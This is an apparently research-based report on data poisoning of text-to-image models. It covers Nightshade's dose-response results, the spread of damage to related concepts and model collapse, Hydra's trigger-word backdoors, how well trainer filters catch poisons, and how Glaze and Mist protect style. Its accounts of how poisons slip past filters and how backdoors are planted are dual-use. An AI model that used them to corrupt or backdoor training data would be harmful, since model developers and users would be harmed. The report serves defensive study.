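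When poisons targeting a single concept made up 1% of the training data, the model drew that concept correctly only 12% of the time but still scored 83% on concepts that had not been poisoned. This confirms that the attack can be precise, but the share of poison was high. If a concept normally appears in 0.1% of captions, poisons at 1% outnumber its clean pictures ten to one.

In another experiment, they poisoned 100 concepts at once with 40 Nightshade pairs each. Each concept's pairs made up 0.08% of the data, more than the 0.05% that 50 poisons made up in Shan and colleagues' updates. The model still drew the poisoned concepts correctly 81% of the time, although the earlier paper's results suggested it would fail on most of them.

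Several differences could account for this. Ding and colleagues used an older model and drew their targets from the 500 most frequent nouns, for which clean pictures are plentiful. A fixed CLIP score is also a different test from a classifier that has to pick one label, and the poisons for the other 99 concepts may have interfered. Together, these explanations suggest that the response to about 50 poisons is less dependable than the 70–80% figure implies.

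### Poisons for one model and later clean training

An attacker usually doesn't know which model the poisoned pairs will train. In tests by Shan and colleagues, poisons made with one model still worked more than 70% of the time on another, so an attacker might need to add more pairs but wouldn't have to make a separate set for each model.

The damage also persists through later training. After Shan and colleagues trained a poisoned model on another 200,000 clean pairs, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. Concept sparsity helps the attacker again here, because 200,000 ordinary pairs contain only about 200 dogs. Training on thousands of dog pictures would be a much stronger remedy, but the developer would have to know that "dog" was the problem. The experiment is therefore more relevant to a developer who hasn't noticed the attack than to one who is trying to repair the damage.

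### Spread to related words

A model that learns to draw cats for "dog" also gets "puppy" and "husky" wrong. Text encoders give related words similar vectors, so a denoiser that changes its response to one tends to change its response to the others. The effect can also spread from a style to artists who work in it. When Shan and colleagues poisoned "fantasy art", the model did worse when asked for a painting by the fantasy illustrator Michael Whelan.

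They measured the spread on SD-XL by sorting concepts according to the distance between their text vectors and that of the poisoned word.

| Distance from the poisoned word | Average number of concepts | Success rate with 100 poisons | With 200 | With 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the word itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
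| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The error rate in the bottom row is no higher than one would expect from an undamaged model, so distant concepts are unaffected. In the row above it, 300 poisons spoiled more than half of the pictures for the 52 concepts at distances between 6 and 9 from the poisoned word. Ding and colleagues, following Shan and colleagues' measurements of synonyms, treat words more than 4.8 apart as unrelated, so all 52 concepts count as unrelated to the poisoned word.

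This makes it harder for a developer to defend a concept by searching only the captions that mention it, since the pairs that damage "husky" may never mention huskies. It also makes the attack less precise. An artist who wants to protect one style will damage neighbouring styles too, and an attacker who hopes to go unnoticed could be discovered in about 70 ways.

### Poisoning hundreds of concepts at once

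Poisoning enough concepts also damages a model's output for unrelated words. Shan and colleagues trained SD-XL on 100 Nightshade pairs for each of 250 concepts and tested it on general prompts. The average CLIP score between prompt and image fell from 0.33 to 0.24, below the 0.26 of AttnGAN, an image generator from 2017. With 500 poisoned concepts, the score fell to 0.21, close to the 0.20 of pure noise.

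Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 pairs each takes 25,000 poisons. If the team added these to the 100,000 clean pairs in the update, a fifth of the training data was poisoned. Reaching the same share with 600 million clean pairs would take about 150 million poisons. The 2% rule gives a much lower figure, about 3 million for 250 concepts as common as "dragon", but it comes from attacks on single concepts, and there is no evidence that it predicts a general collapse.

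Ding and colleagues studied this effect, which they call model implosion, in more detail. They replaced clean pairs in a fine-tuning set of 50,000 with poisons, 40 for each poisoned concept. They tested the model on 1,000 common nouns, at least half of which they had not poisoned.

| Concepts poisoned | Poisoned share of the data | Correct pictures, mislabelled pairs | Correct pictures, Nightshade pairs |
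|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 8% | 65% | 73% |
| 250 | 20% | 43% | 62% |
| 500 | 40% | 36% | 57% |

When Nightshade pairs poisoned 500 concepts, the model drew 55% of unpoisoned nouns correctly, about the same as the 58% for poisoned ones. Mislabelled pairs did more damage at every step, although Nightshade pairs had done more when only one concept was poisoned. One plausible reason is that a small perturbation moves a photograph's latent only part of the way to the destination concept, while a mislabelled pair uses an actual picture of that concept, such as a cat.

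Other models were more fragile. Mislabelled pairs for 100 concepts cut the share of SD-XL pictures that were both correct and visually appealing from 88% to 50%. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share fell from 89% to 18%, and many of the pictures were a single block of colour. Ding and colleagues suspect that the image decoders of these newer models are less able to turn an unusual latent into a recognisable picture. A model they trained from scratch on 150,000 pairs also collapsed, so the problem isn't limited to fine-tuning.

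### Why unrelated concepts fail

Ding and colleagues propose an explanation based on cross-attention, the layers in the denoiser that connect each word of a prompt with regions of the picture. These connections can be displayed as a map, and in an undamaged model the map for "bird" shows the outline of a bird. After an attack that turned birds into chandeliers, it showed the outline of a chandelier, so the model had learned a wrong but clear association. After attacks on hundreds of concepts, the maps for unpoisoned words such as "seashell" became scattered dots.

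To explain the difference, the team treats training as a matching problem between a space of images and a space of texts. They define a quantity called alignment difficulty, which is higher when the training pairs are harder to reconcile. For a pair with image x and text y, it is

AD(x, y) = α · D(x, y) + (1 − α) · S(x, y)

D(x, y) is the distance between the image and its own text. S(x, y) measures whether the pair fits in with the others. For every other pair (xₖ, yₖ) in the dataset, one takes the distance between the two images and the distance between the two texts, and S is the average gap between them:

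S(x, y) = average over k of |D_img(x, xₖ) − D_txt(y, yₖ)|

The team sets α at 0.8, which gives the first term more weight, and averages AD over all pairs to get a value for the whole dataset.

Suppose the captions "dog" and "cat" are 0.7 apart. A clean photograph of a dog is also 0.7 from a photograph of a cat, so the gap between caption distance and image distance is zero. A poisoned image captioned "dog" whose features resemble a cat's is only 0.1 from the cat photograph, so the gap is 0.6. The model can fit this one poisoned association by learning that "dog" means cat. But if other poisoned pairs link "cat" to hats and "hat" to bicycles, while clean pairs still link each word to the right images, every adjustment makes some other pair fit worse.

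Ding and colleagues prove that poisons can be arranged so that alignment difficulty rises with the number of poisoned concepts, provided the clean concepts are well separated. They conjecture, but do not prove, that a model collapses when the difficulty gets too high. They suggest that it then learns something like a weighted average of the conflicting images, such as a dog, a cat and a hat, which doesn't look like any recognizable object.

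The measurements only partly support this account. Higher difficulty goes with worse pictures within each type of attack, but not across the two types. Nightshade pairs for 500 concepts raise the dataset's difficulty from 0.441 to 0.465 and leave 47% of the pictures both correct and appealing. Mislabelled pairs for 100 concepts produce a higher difficulty, 0.470, but leave 58% that meet both criteria. And S, the term that describes conflict between pairs, falls slightly as the number of poisons increases, so the whole rise in difficulty comes from D.

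The choice of encoder may be responsible. Ding and colleagues calculated all the distances with CLIP, whereas Nightshade is designed to shift the generator's latents. Recalculating the difficulty from those latents would test this.

It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from the number of poisoned concepts and how much from the amount of poison, because the main experiments increase both together. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes, eight classes were poisoned and about a third of the training data was mislabelled. The model still drew the two clean classes correctly 87% of the time, so a large share of poison was not enough to ruin the unpoisoned classes. In a similar test on ImageNet, accuracy for unpoisoned classes dropped from 74% to 19%, but by then every pair in the fine-tuning set was mislabelled, so a large drop is unsurprising.

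Repair by further training was slow. With 500 concepts poisoned by Nightshade pairs, the model drew 57% of its pictures correctly, down from 90% originally. Ding and colleagues then trained it on clean data, which raised the figure to 70% after 10,000 pairs and only 73% after 30,000. They recommend going back to a saved copy from before the attack. A collapse is easy to notice, unlike a single corrupted word, and for a developer who keeps such copies and tests each update, recovery takes some computing time and a search for the bad data.

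### Planting many associations without a collapse

A model can learn hundreds of false associations without collapsing. In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study backdoors in models that people download, modify and share again. They treat collapse as an obstacle for attackers and try to avoid it. In their main example, eight attackers plant a total of 500 associations in one model, and about 95% of the attacks succeed while ordinary prompts still produce good pictures.

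Hydra preserves the normal meaning of each word. The model still draws a stop sign for "stop sign" unless the prompt also contains a rare trigger word. Hydra searches for triggers that interfere as little as possible with one another and with other concepts. It then trains the text encoder to keep the triggered meanings apart, and fine-tunes the generator on a mixture of poisoned and clean examples that includes safeguards against a trigger affecting the wrong concept.

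Hydra removes most of the conflict and the model stays intact, which fits the idea that conflict causes the collapse. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model's weights and runs the training, so their result doesn't make Nightshade more dangerous. Someone who can only post pictures on the web controls neither the loss function nor the rest of the data. Nightshade's users also have a different aim, which is to make the ordinary word stop working, and that makes conflict with clean data unavoidable.

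### Evidence from outside the original group

Most of the figures above come from one research group in Chicago. The closest thing to an independent replication is Lee and colleagues' test of their hardened encoder, in which Nightshade poisons worked against the standard encoder. The test used a different perturbation limit from the original work, so it confirms that the poisons work but not how many pairs are needed. There seems to be no independent published test of the claim that 50 to 100 pairs are enough, or of the 2% rule.

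The generators in Shan and colleagues' and Ding and colleagues' experiments all use a U-Net, an older denoiser design in which separate cross-attention layers bring in the text. Qwen-Image and many other recent generators use transformers that process text and image together. These still learn from a latent and a caption, so there is no obvious reason why they should be immune. But corrupting a concept in them could take more or fewer poisoned pairs, particularly if the image encoder has changed as well. No one appears to have published a comparable count for a transformer-based generator.

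No developer is publicly known to have confirmed that Nightshade damaged a model in use. This is weak evidence that Nightshade failed, because a company that found "dog" broken in a test version would go back to the previous version and have little reason to announce it. Developers would also have no damage to report if a filter removed the poisons or there were too few to matter, and public information isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

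Supporters of Glaze and Nightshade often cite the tools' popularity. *Light in the darkness*, from TU Darmstadt, puts their combined downloads at more than 8.8 million, and the University of Cambridge (2025) put them at almost nine million in June 2025. These figures show that many people wanted some protection against AI training, but not how many of the downloads were of Nightshade, how many people then treated a picture, or how many treated pictures ended up in a training set.

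Even a large number of poisons could be spread too thinly to work. The captions in LAION-Aesthetics cover more than 10,000 nouns for objects. If a million Nightshade pictures reached a dataset of that size and were divided evenly, each noun would get about 100 poisons, while the extrapolated requirement for "dragon" is 2,500 to 12,500. Artists don't spread their work evenly, and fantasy illustrators might well produce a disproportionate number of dragons. But their poisons would also need to share a target, because poisons that turn dragons into cars and poisons that turn them into cakes partly cancel one another out.

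## How Nightshade fares against a trainer's filters

A poisoned image-caption pair can do damage only if the trainer keeps it. Most developers already discard mismatched pairs, and those who suspect poisoning can look for other signs. Shan and colleagues tried five such checks on Nightshade and found that none stopped it.

Nightshade's developers made 300 poisons for each object or style they attacked, and tested both a model they trained from scratch and SD-XL in continued training. They assumed that the trainer knows how the attacker makes the poisons and has the model the attacker used. Four of the five checks appear with the same results in the paper's first version, *Prompt-Specific Poisoning Attacks on Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023). The fifth, which examines gradients, was added later.

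### Filtering by CLIP score

A CLIP-score filter is the check closest to what developers already do. The team set the cut-off to discard 10% of clean LAION pairs. At that setting, the filter caught 89% of mislabelled pairs but only 47% of Nightshade pairs, and discarding the flagged Nightshade pairs lowered the attack success rate by less than 4 percentage points.

The filter had so little effect mainly because the attacker had more poisons than needed. Catching 47% of 300 poisons leaves 159, and 100 were enough for an 85% success rate on SD-XL. The same filter would matter more against an attacker who had placed only 60 poisons, since about 32 would survive.

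The filter can also be judged by how many more pairs an attacker has to place. For 100 pairs to survive filtering, an attacker needs to place about 189 Nightshade pairs or about 909 mislabelled ones. Mislabelling already required more pairs without the filter, roughly 750 for a success rate of 85%. With the filter, that rises to about 6,800, against 189 for Nightshade.

These estimates assume, perhaps wrongly, that the poisons that pass the filter are as strong as those it removes. If a cat photograph scores well against a dog caption, the caption is probably vague and so teaches the model less about dogs. Similarly, a Nightshade photograph that scores well may have been barely changed by the perturbation.

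### The same filter on a realistic mixture

In the continued-training experiments, the team added the poisons to 100,000 clean pairs. With 300 poisons for one concept, the reported rates give the following counts.

| | Mislabelled pairs | Nightshade pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons caught, out of 300 | 267 | 141 |
| Poisons left in the data | 33 | 159 |
| Clean pairs discarded, out of 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
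| Precision at this mixture | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Precision in the paper | 91% | 63% |

The last two rows are far apart because precision depends on how common the poisons are. Write r for the recall, f for the false positive rate, P for the number of poisoned pairs and C for the number of clean ones:

precision = rP / (rP + fC)

With 100,000 clean pairs and a false positive rate of 10%, the filter wrongly flags 10,000 pairs. Even if it caught all 300 poisons, its precision would be only 2.9%. To reach 63% precision while catching 141 poisons, it could flag no more than 83 clean pairs, a false positive rate below 0.1%.

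The reported precisions must therefore come from test sets with a much larger share of poison. Solving the formula for C/P gives about 2.8 clean pairs per poison in the Nightshade test and 0.9 in the test on mislabelled pairs. An update with 300 poisons and 100,000 clean pairs has 333 clean pairs per poison.

The precision reported for the team's check on training loss is also inconsistent with the other figures. On Nightshade, the check has the same recall (47%) and false positive rate (10%) as the CLIP-score filter, but a different precision (73%). Two filters with the same recall and false positive rate must have the same precision on the same data, so either the tests used different mixes of poisoned and clean images or at least one of the numbers is wrong. Recall and false positive rate don't depend on the mix, so they are the better guide to what a trainer could expect.

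The size of the clean set is slightly uncertain because the paper's main text gives 100,000 LAION pairs and an appendix gives 50,000. With 50,000, the filter would discard 5,000 clean pairs and its precision on Nightshade would be 2.7%.

If a trainer discards flagged pairs automatically, low precision only means losing clean data. Low precision is a bigger problem for a trainer who wants to find out whether someone has attacked the dataset. An employee would have to inspect about 72 flagged pairs for each Nightshade poison, and the poison would look like an ordinary, correctly captioned photograph.

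Losing a tenth of the clean data may not be a serious loss. Developers often discard far more than that to improve quality, and the best filters in the DataComp experiments removed most of the pool. A trainer who already filters strictly might have dropped many of the same pairs anyway.

### Whether Nightshade "passes" the filter

Nightshade only partly evades the CLIP-score filter, which caught 47% of its poisons. The filter would have caught only 10% if the poisons had the same spread of CLIP scores as clean pairs, so the score partly distinguishes the two.

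If the scores of clean and poisoned pairs follow bell curves of equal width, the reported rates would put the average Nightshade pair about 1.2 standard deviations below the average clean pair, and the average mislabelled pair about 2.5 below. By this rough estimate, Nightshade lowers the score about half as much as replacing the dog with a cat. A randomly chosen Nightshade pair would score lower than a randomly chosen clean one about 80% of the time.

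This estimate is approximate because real LAION scores don't form a bell curve: LAION's own filter cut off the lower end. Still, it fits poorly with Shan and colleagues' statement that their perturbations have "limited impact on the features extracted by alignment models". The perturbations seem to affect CLIP less than they affect the generator, but the effect on CLIP may be considerable.

It is also possible that the perturbation didn't lower the scores. Nightshade selects captions that concentrate on the target concept, and those pairs may have scored below average before anyone altered the photographs. Scoring the same pairs before and after the perturbation would test this, but the paper and its appendix don't include that comparison or any distribution of scores for clean or poisoned training pairs. They report CLIP scores only for pictures that the models generated.

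Without the distribution of the poisons' CLIP scores, it is impossible to calculate how many would survive the cut-offs that developers use. The English pairs in LAION-5B had already passed LAION's cut-off of 0.28, so a filter that uses the same version of CLIP and removes another tenth of them needs a higher cut-off. LAION's own rule would therefore catch no more than 47% of the poisons, and probably fewer. DataComp's top-30% rule would catch about as many as LAION's, because its cut-off under that version of CLIP was 0.281.

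At least half of Nightshade's poisoned images survive a filter that is probably stricter than the common ones. That is enough for the attack to work when the attacker has supplied 300 poisoned images, but it doesn't show that their CLIP scores match those of correctly captioned images.

Some other attacks are harder to catch with a CLIP-score filter. Li and colleagues applied a plain one to 19 attacks on other kinds of image-text model, not including Nightshade, with the cut-off set to discard about 5% of clean pairs. The filter caught more than 90% of the poisons in six attacks and less than 10% in ten. It caught none in Shadowcast and MP-Nav, two attacks on vision-language models. Discarding 5% of pairs at random would have caught about 5% of the poisons, so the poisons in these two attacks must match their captions better than many clean pairs do.

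A filter's measured success against a single attack can depend on the set-up. In Li and colleagues' main comparison, the CLIP-score filter had a recall of 98% on BadCLIP, a backdoor attack on CLIP. In a separate experiment on five attacks, including BadCLIP, the CLIP-score filter caught at most 13% of the poisons from any one attack. The 47% figure for Nightshade comes from a single team and set-up, and could change substantially with another version of CLIP or another selection of source pairs.

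Using a more capable model to check captions doesn't necessarily help. Li and colleagues also tested VDC, a filter that uses a vision-language model to look for inconsistencies between picture and text. It caught 14% of the Shadowcast poisons and none of the MP-Nav poisons, while discarding 23% of the clean pairs in both tests. If a poison's picture shows what its caption describes, even a better model has no inconsistency to detect.

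### Training loss and gradients

Filtering by training loss looks more promising, because the trainer computes the loss with the generator's own image encoder. When a clean pretrained model processes a Nightshade pair, the image's cat-like latent doesn't match the dog caption, so the loss should be high. The trainer can calculate the loss for every pair and discard the pairs with the highest losses.

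In Shan and colleagues' test, flagging high-loss pairs caught 47% of the Nightshade poisons at a false positive rate of 10%. Removing the flagged pairs reduced attack success by less than 5 points. The team explains that web data are so varied and noisy that many clean pairs also have a high loss. They add that discarding those clean pairs would probably hurt the model, because unusual examples help it handle unusual prompts, but they didn't measure this harm.

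The team attributes the CLIP-score filter's failure to the difference between CLIP's encoder and the generator's. This result complicates that explanation, because the loss uses an encoder of the kind that Nightshade targets, yet filtering by loss had no better recall. Using the right encoder is evidently not enough if the measurement also varies widely among clean pairs.

Raw loss varies for reasons unrelated to the caption's accuracy. An image of a crowded street is harder to predict than one of a plain wall, whatever the caption. The loss also depends on the random number t and the random noise that training mixes with the latent, so a single calculation can be misleadingly high or low. Averaging over several draws of t and the noise would reduce this randomness, but not the differences between images.

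A filter might make fewer mistakes if it compared the losses of different captions on the same picture. Suppose the poisoned dog photograph has a loss of 0.20 with its own caption and 0.15 with "a cat", while a clean street scene has 0.30 with its own caption and 0.34 with "a cat". Filtering on raw loss would discard the street scene first, but filtering on the difference would pick out the dog photograph, because its latent fits a caption about cats better than its own. Shan and colleagues filtered on raw loss, so their result doesn't rule out this method. The comparison would require several passes through the denoiser for every image-caption pair, and the trainer would need a good list of alternative captions.

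Shan and colleagues later added a gradient check. The trainer computes each pair's gradient and looks for those that are far from the rest, because a dog caption with a cat-like latent should push the model in an unusual direction. Nightshade withstood this check as well.

Filtering out gradient outliers probably fails for much the same reason as filtering by loss. A pair that the model predicts badly tends to have a large gradient, whether it is a poison or a clean photograph with a useless caption. Nightshade is also effective because its poisons push the model in similar directions, and a group of 300 similar gradients may not look like outliers.

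Gradients also take up a lot of storage. For a denoiser with 20 billion weights, such as Qwen-Image's, the gradient for each pair contains 20 billion numbers. At two bytes per number, the gradients for 100,000 pairs would take up about 4 petabytes. In practice a trainer would have to compress them heavily or use gradients from only part of the network.

### Counting how often each concept appears

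Adding 300 dog pairs to a dataset makes dogs more common in it, which a trainer might notice without inspecting individual pairs. *Prompt-Specific Poisoning Attacks on Text-to-Image Generative Models* measured how much concept frequencies vary naturally by comparing two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B, and repeated the comparison ten times. On average, more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30% between the two samples.

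In the dataset for the model trained from scratch, 300 poisons changed the frequency of more than 91% of the poisoned concepts by less than 30%. A trainer who investigated every change above 30% would needlessly investigate about a fifth of all concepts and miss nine out of ten poisoned ones. Real collections vary even more, because news, fashions and the countries a crawler visits all affect what they contain.

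This argument is sound for a large dataset but much weaker for the small updates in which Nightshade needs the fewest pairs. Adding 300 poisons raises a concept's frequency by less than 30% only if the dataset contains more than 1,000 clean pairs for it. The model trained from scratch had an average of 2,260 per concept. An update of 100,000 pairs contains only about 100 pictures of dogs, so 300 poisons would raise the number to 400. This fourfold increase would be obvious, because chance differences between samples of this size are usually around 10 or 15 pictures.

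A more careful attacker could use 50 poisons, raising the dog count from 100 to 150. That would still be unusual for dogs, but it could go unnoticed among thousands of other concepts, because most appear fewer than 40 times in such an update and some will rise by half just by chance.

Frequency analysis also relies on poisoned pairs adding to the number of pictures of a concept. An artist who applies Nightshade to a dragon picture would often have posted it anyway, so the number of dragon pictures stays the same and only the latents of the treated ones change. Frequency analysis is therefore better at catching an outsider who posts large numbers of dog pictures than artists who treat their normal work.

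If an alarm does go off, the trainer learns which concept needs repair but not which pairs are poisoned. The trainer would then have to replace all 400 pairs or find another way to identify the poisoned ones.

### New captions from BLIP

The remaining check replaces all the web captions. Shan and colleagues used BLIP, an image-captioning model, to caption every picture in a poisoned dataset, then trained on the pictures with their new captions. The attack success rate fell by less than 6 points for both the model trained from scratch and SD-XL.

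BLIP's captions often mentioned the poisoned concept or something related to it. The team expected this, because most captioning models build on models like CLIP, which the perturbation affects less than it affects a generator. Given the altered photograph of the sleeping dog, BLIP writes a caption about a dog. The trainer has then recreated the poison, because the new pair again combines text about a dog with a latent like that of a cat.

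The better a captioning model describes what a person would see, the more reliably it gives a poisoned image the caption the poison needs. Shan and colleagues nevertheless write that the defence depends on a robust captioning model that extracts correct text from poisoned images. To defuse an image with a cat-like latent, the captioning model would have to make the same mistake as the generator's encoder and write "cat". The caption would then match the latent, and the pair would teach the generator little that is false.

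Re-captioning should work well against the crude attack, which relies on mislabelled pairs. A captioning model would describe a photograph of a cat as a cat, removing the false association. Re-captioning also takes away the attacker's control over the text, so Nightshade's selection of captions that concentrate on the target concept no longer has any effect.

BLIP writes short captions, but developers now use vision-language models that can write much longer ones. A paragraph that also describes the sofa, the cushions and the light might weaken the link between the word "dog" and the latent, though repeated mentions of the dog might offset this. Poisons for artistic styles could lose more of their effect, since a captioning model may describe what a painting shows without naming its style. Shan and colleagues report one upper limit on the fall in success for both models, without separating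 styles from objects.

The test also did not include attacks on the captioning model. Perturbations designed to fool that model could make it write false captions, and re-captioning would then be another way to poison the data.

### A filter built for the poison

Shan and colleagues tested CLIP-score filtering with a general-purpose alignment model. They note that a trainer might be able to customise such a model so that Nightshade's perturbations affect it too, which would help the filter detect the poisons more reliably. They left this to future work, and nobody appears to have published such a filter for Nightshade since.

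A trainer could build such a filter by scoring captions against the generator's latents instead of the pixels. The trainer would take image-caption pairs from a trusted source, convert the images into latents, and train a small network to match latents with captions, using the same kind of loss as CLIP. A poisoned dog photograph with a cat-like latent should score badly against its dog caption. The filter would add only a modest amount of computation, since the trainer has to compute the latents for training anyway.

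The filter's main advantage is that it would check the latent, which the attack depends on shifting. If a dog image's latent stays dog-like, the denoiser learns nothing false from it. Poisons made with a different generator would also have to shift the trainer's latents to work.

The filter might not catch nearly all the poisons. The loss test also used latents and missed more than half of them, although it measured the match with the caption only indirectly. A small perturbation may move the latent only part of the way towards a cat, into a region that also contains unusual dogs. An attacker who knew about the filter could search for a perturbation that misleads both networks. If the filter's own training data contained Nightshade pairs, it could also learn to treat cat-like latents as a good match for "dog".

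A trainer could also run each picture through both Lee and colleagues' hardened encoder and the standard one, and flag pictures whose two latents differ widely. A clean photograph should produce similar latents, whereas a Nightshade photograph should produce latents resembling a dog's in one encoder and a cat's in the other. Lee and colleagues didn't test their encoder as a detector, but its additional training took only 5,000 steps, so a trial would need little compute.

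Speed is an obstacle for more elaborate methods. *Prompt-Specific Poisoning Attacks on Text-to-Image Generative Models* argues that screening hundreds of millions of images would be very costly unless a detector needs only a few seconds for each. Even a few seconds seems too slow, since at one second of GPU time per image, screening 600 million images would take about 167,000 GPU hours, more than the team's estimate for training the first version of Stable Diffusion. At that speed, a detector would still be practical for an update of 100,000 pairs, which would take about 28 hours.

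A trainer can also ignore the caption and look for the perturbation. Martin and colleagues describe the signals that Glaze and Nightshade leave as "visually subtle yet consistently detectable". Anyone can run Nightshade on their own pictures and use the results to train a detector. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a detector trained this way caught 99.98% of Nightshade images in tests and flagged no clean ones.

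Shan and colleagues argue that Nightshade could still help artists if trainers learn to recognise and discard the images it alters, because the perturbation would then act as a do-not-train notice that trainers have a reason to respect. This depends on trainers discarding the images, but LightShed can also remove the perturbation, which would allow trainers to keep the images.

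## Glaze and Mist: protecting an artist's style from fine-tuning

Nightshade targets developers who train a base model, the general model that others use or adapt. For many artists, the more immediate threat is someone who downloads a few of their pictures and fine-tunes a private copy of Stable Diffusion to imitate them. Glaze and Mist, both released in 2023, alter artworks to disrupt this fine-tuning. Glaze shifts an image's features much as Nightshade does, but is a weak poison for base models.

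### Copying a style from 20 pictures

A prompt such as "a painting in the style of Greg Rutkowski" works on an ordinary image generator because the training data include many of Rutkowski's paintings captioned with his name. The same prompt usually fails for less famous artists. People copy these artists by fine-tuning a public model on as few as 20 works, according to *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers needed 18 minutes on average to do this on a cheap graphics card. A Reddit user copied the American illustrator Hollie Mengert's style this way and published the resulting model.

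To reproduce this kind of style mimicry, the team captioned each picture with a model and then added the artist's name, producing captions such as "mountain range by Vincent van Gogh". Fine-tuning teaches the text-to-image model to connect the name with what the pictures have in common.

Fine-tuning methods differ in what they train. DreamBooth updates the denoiser's weights, and LoRA trains a small set of additional weights. Textual inversion leaves the model unchanged and learns only a vector for one new word. None of them normally changes the image encoder.

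### Glaze: moving the style and keeping the content

Glaze starts by choosing a target style that differs clearly from the artist's own, such as Van Gogh's for an artist who paints smooth, realistic portraits. A style-transfer model then repaints the artwork in the target style, keeping the subject and composition. Finally, an optimiser searches for a perturbation that gives the original artwork features like those of the repainted version. With s for the artwork, T for the target style and Ω(s, T) for the repainted version, it minimises

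‖E(s + δ) − E(Ω(s, T))‖²

plus the same penalty for visible changes as Nightshade, with a smaller perceptual budget, p = 0.05.

The repainted version lets Glaze use its limited changes to the image on style rather than content. Suppose an image has four features, two for content and two for style, and a harbour scene has the values (5, 1, 2, 0). The same harbour in Van Gogh's style has (5, 1, 0, 3), so the squared distance between them is 4 + 9 = 13, all from style. A Van Gogh painting of sunflowers might have (0, 4, 0, 3). Its squared distance from the original harbour scene is 47, of which 34 comes from content. Real features don't separate this neatly, but the team found that methods that shift all features indiscriminately work much worse. The best of three older tools they adapted reached a success rate of 41%.

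Shan and colleagues showed artists four originals beside four imitations and asked whether the protection had worked. The artists judged it successful in 4.6% of ratings without Glaze and 93.3% with it. The success rate with Glaze was about 92% when the team made the imitations with Scenario.gg, a commercial service whose fine-tuning method they didn't know.

These ratings measure the opinion of artists, who are more demanding than most viewers. The artists also counted an imitation as a failure if it was simply a bad picture. Several artists who were shown imitations made from unprotected art said they could see differences from the originals but doubted that the public would notice. A customer looking for a cheap substitute might therefore accept some imitations that the artists rejected.

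### Mist: disrupting the encoder and the denoising loss

Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, combine two ways of disrupting training. One makes the artwork hard for the denoiser to learn from, by searching for a perturbation that increases its training loss. The other moves the artwork's latent towards that of an unrelated target image y, such as a dense pattern of repeated "MIST" logos. The combined objective is to maximise

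w · L(s + δ) − ‖E(s + δ) − E(y)‖

L is the denoising loss, averaged over random noise, and w sets its weight relative to the encoder term. Instead of using LPIPS, Mist caps the change in each pixel at 17 steps on a 255-step scale.

Liang and Wu tested the terms separately and together, mainly on Van Gogh's paintings. For each setting, they generated 50 pictures and used an automatic comparison of image features to measure what share resembled the originals.

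| Perturbation | Resemble the originals after textual inversion | Resemble the originals after DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% |
| Denoising loss only | 2% | 38% |
| Encoder term only | 4% | 26% |
| Both, with w = 10,000 | 22% | 10% |

Attacking the denoising loss works best against textual inversion, which leaves the denoiser as it was when Mist computed the perturbation. DreamBooth changes the denoiser during training, so a perturbation computed against the old weights loses some of its effect. The encoder stays fixed under both methods, which helps explain why the encoder term works better than the denoising loss against DreamBooth.

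The combination is a compromise for an artist who can't know which method a mimic will use. Its results didn't change consistently with w, and Liang and Wu suspect that the two terms partly interfere with each other. The protection was also weak after the treated paintings were cropped and resized. DreamBooth then produced pictures resembling the originals 72% of the time, compared with 88% without protection.

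Mist's perturbations are easier to see than Glaze's, especially at high strength, and Martin and colleagues note that Mist's developers did less testing with artists. Glaze's developers set their perturbation budget partly based on a survey in which more than 92% of 1,156 artists were willing to post work altered at p = 0.05. About a third were willing at p = 0.2, where the changes are plainly visible.

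### How they differ from Nightshade

| | Glaze and Mist | Nightshade |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stop a fine-tuned model from copying one artist's style | Make a base model draw the wrong thing for an ordinary word |
| Images that must be altered | Most of the 10 to 20 used for fine-tuning, by design | A small share of the pictures related to the concept |
| Who is affected | The person fine-tuning a copy, and anyone who uses that copy | Everyone who uses the base model |
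| What the caption does | Usually comes from the mimic and ties the pictures to the artist's name | Comes with the poison and contains the word to be corrupted |

The Nightshade paper describes Glaze and Mist as requiring that most images be altered, but Glaze's own tests were more favourable. When an artist had treated only a quarter of the pictures in the mimic's training set, raters still judged the protection successful 87.2% of the time. This matters to established artists because their older work is already online and in other people's collections.

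### Why altered features alone make a weak poison

Before designing Nightshade, Shan and colleagues tried using Glaze to poison a base model. Their Nightshade paper reports that a successful attack took 800 samples, about as many as the mislabelled-pair attack. For "dog", that would be about eight poisoned pictures for every clean one in the team's training updates. In fine-tuning, however, Glaze worked with one treated picture for every three untreated ones.

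This is partly because style mimicry is easier to spoil. The Glaze paper argues that any shift in the learned style produces a blend, such as a realistic portrait with Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes, and that the blend is useless to a mimic whether or not it is coherent. But a dog with slightly cat-like fur is still a dog, so an attack on "dog" has to move the model much further before its pictures count as wrong.

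Even a complete change of features isn't enough to make a potent poison. The mislabelled-pair attack uses photographs with the features of real cats, but it still needs hundreds of them, probably in part because they vary so much. Glaze has a similar problem when used as a poison, because its target for each picture is a repainted version of that picture. The targets share a style but differ in everything else, whereas Nightshade selects pairs that are similar to one another.

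Styles may be easier to poison than objects. In the Nightshade team's tests, mislabelled pairs corrupted styles more effectively, probably because a style affects the whole picture while an object occupies only part of it. The figure of 800 might therefore be lower for an attack on "impressionism" than for one on "dog".

### What a CLIP-score filter does with protected art

A protected painting of a harbour still looks like a harbour, so a caption that describes the harbour still fits. Glaze is also designed to leave content features unchanged, and it allows smaller changes to the image than Nightshade does. A CLIP-score filter should therefore keep most protected pictures whose captions matched them well before treatment. The captioning model in Shan and colleagues' mimicry tests described treated artworks correctly, which supports this, but the Glaze paper gives no CLIP scores for treated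 pictures and their captions.

Captions that name a style are a possible exception. CLIP recognises styles fairly well, with the correct genre among its top three guesses for 96.4% of a sample of WikiArt paintings. If Glaze's perturbation affected CLIP as well as the generator, an impressionist painting of a harbour might match the caption "impressionist painting" less closely than before. Glaze computes its perturbation against the generator's encoder, so the effect may be small.

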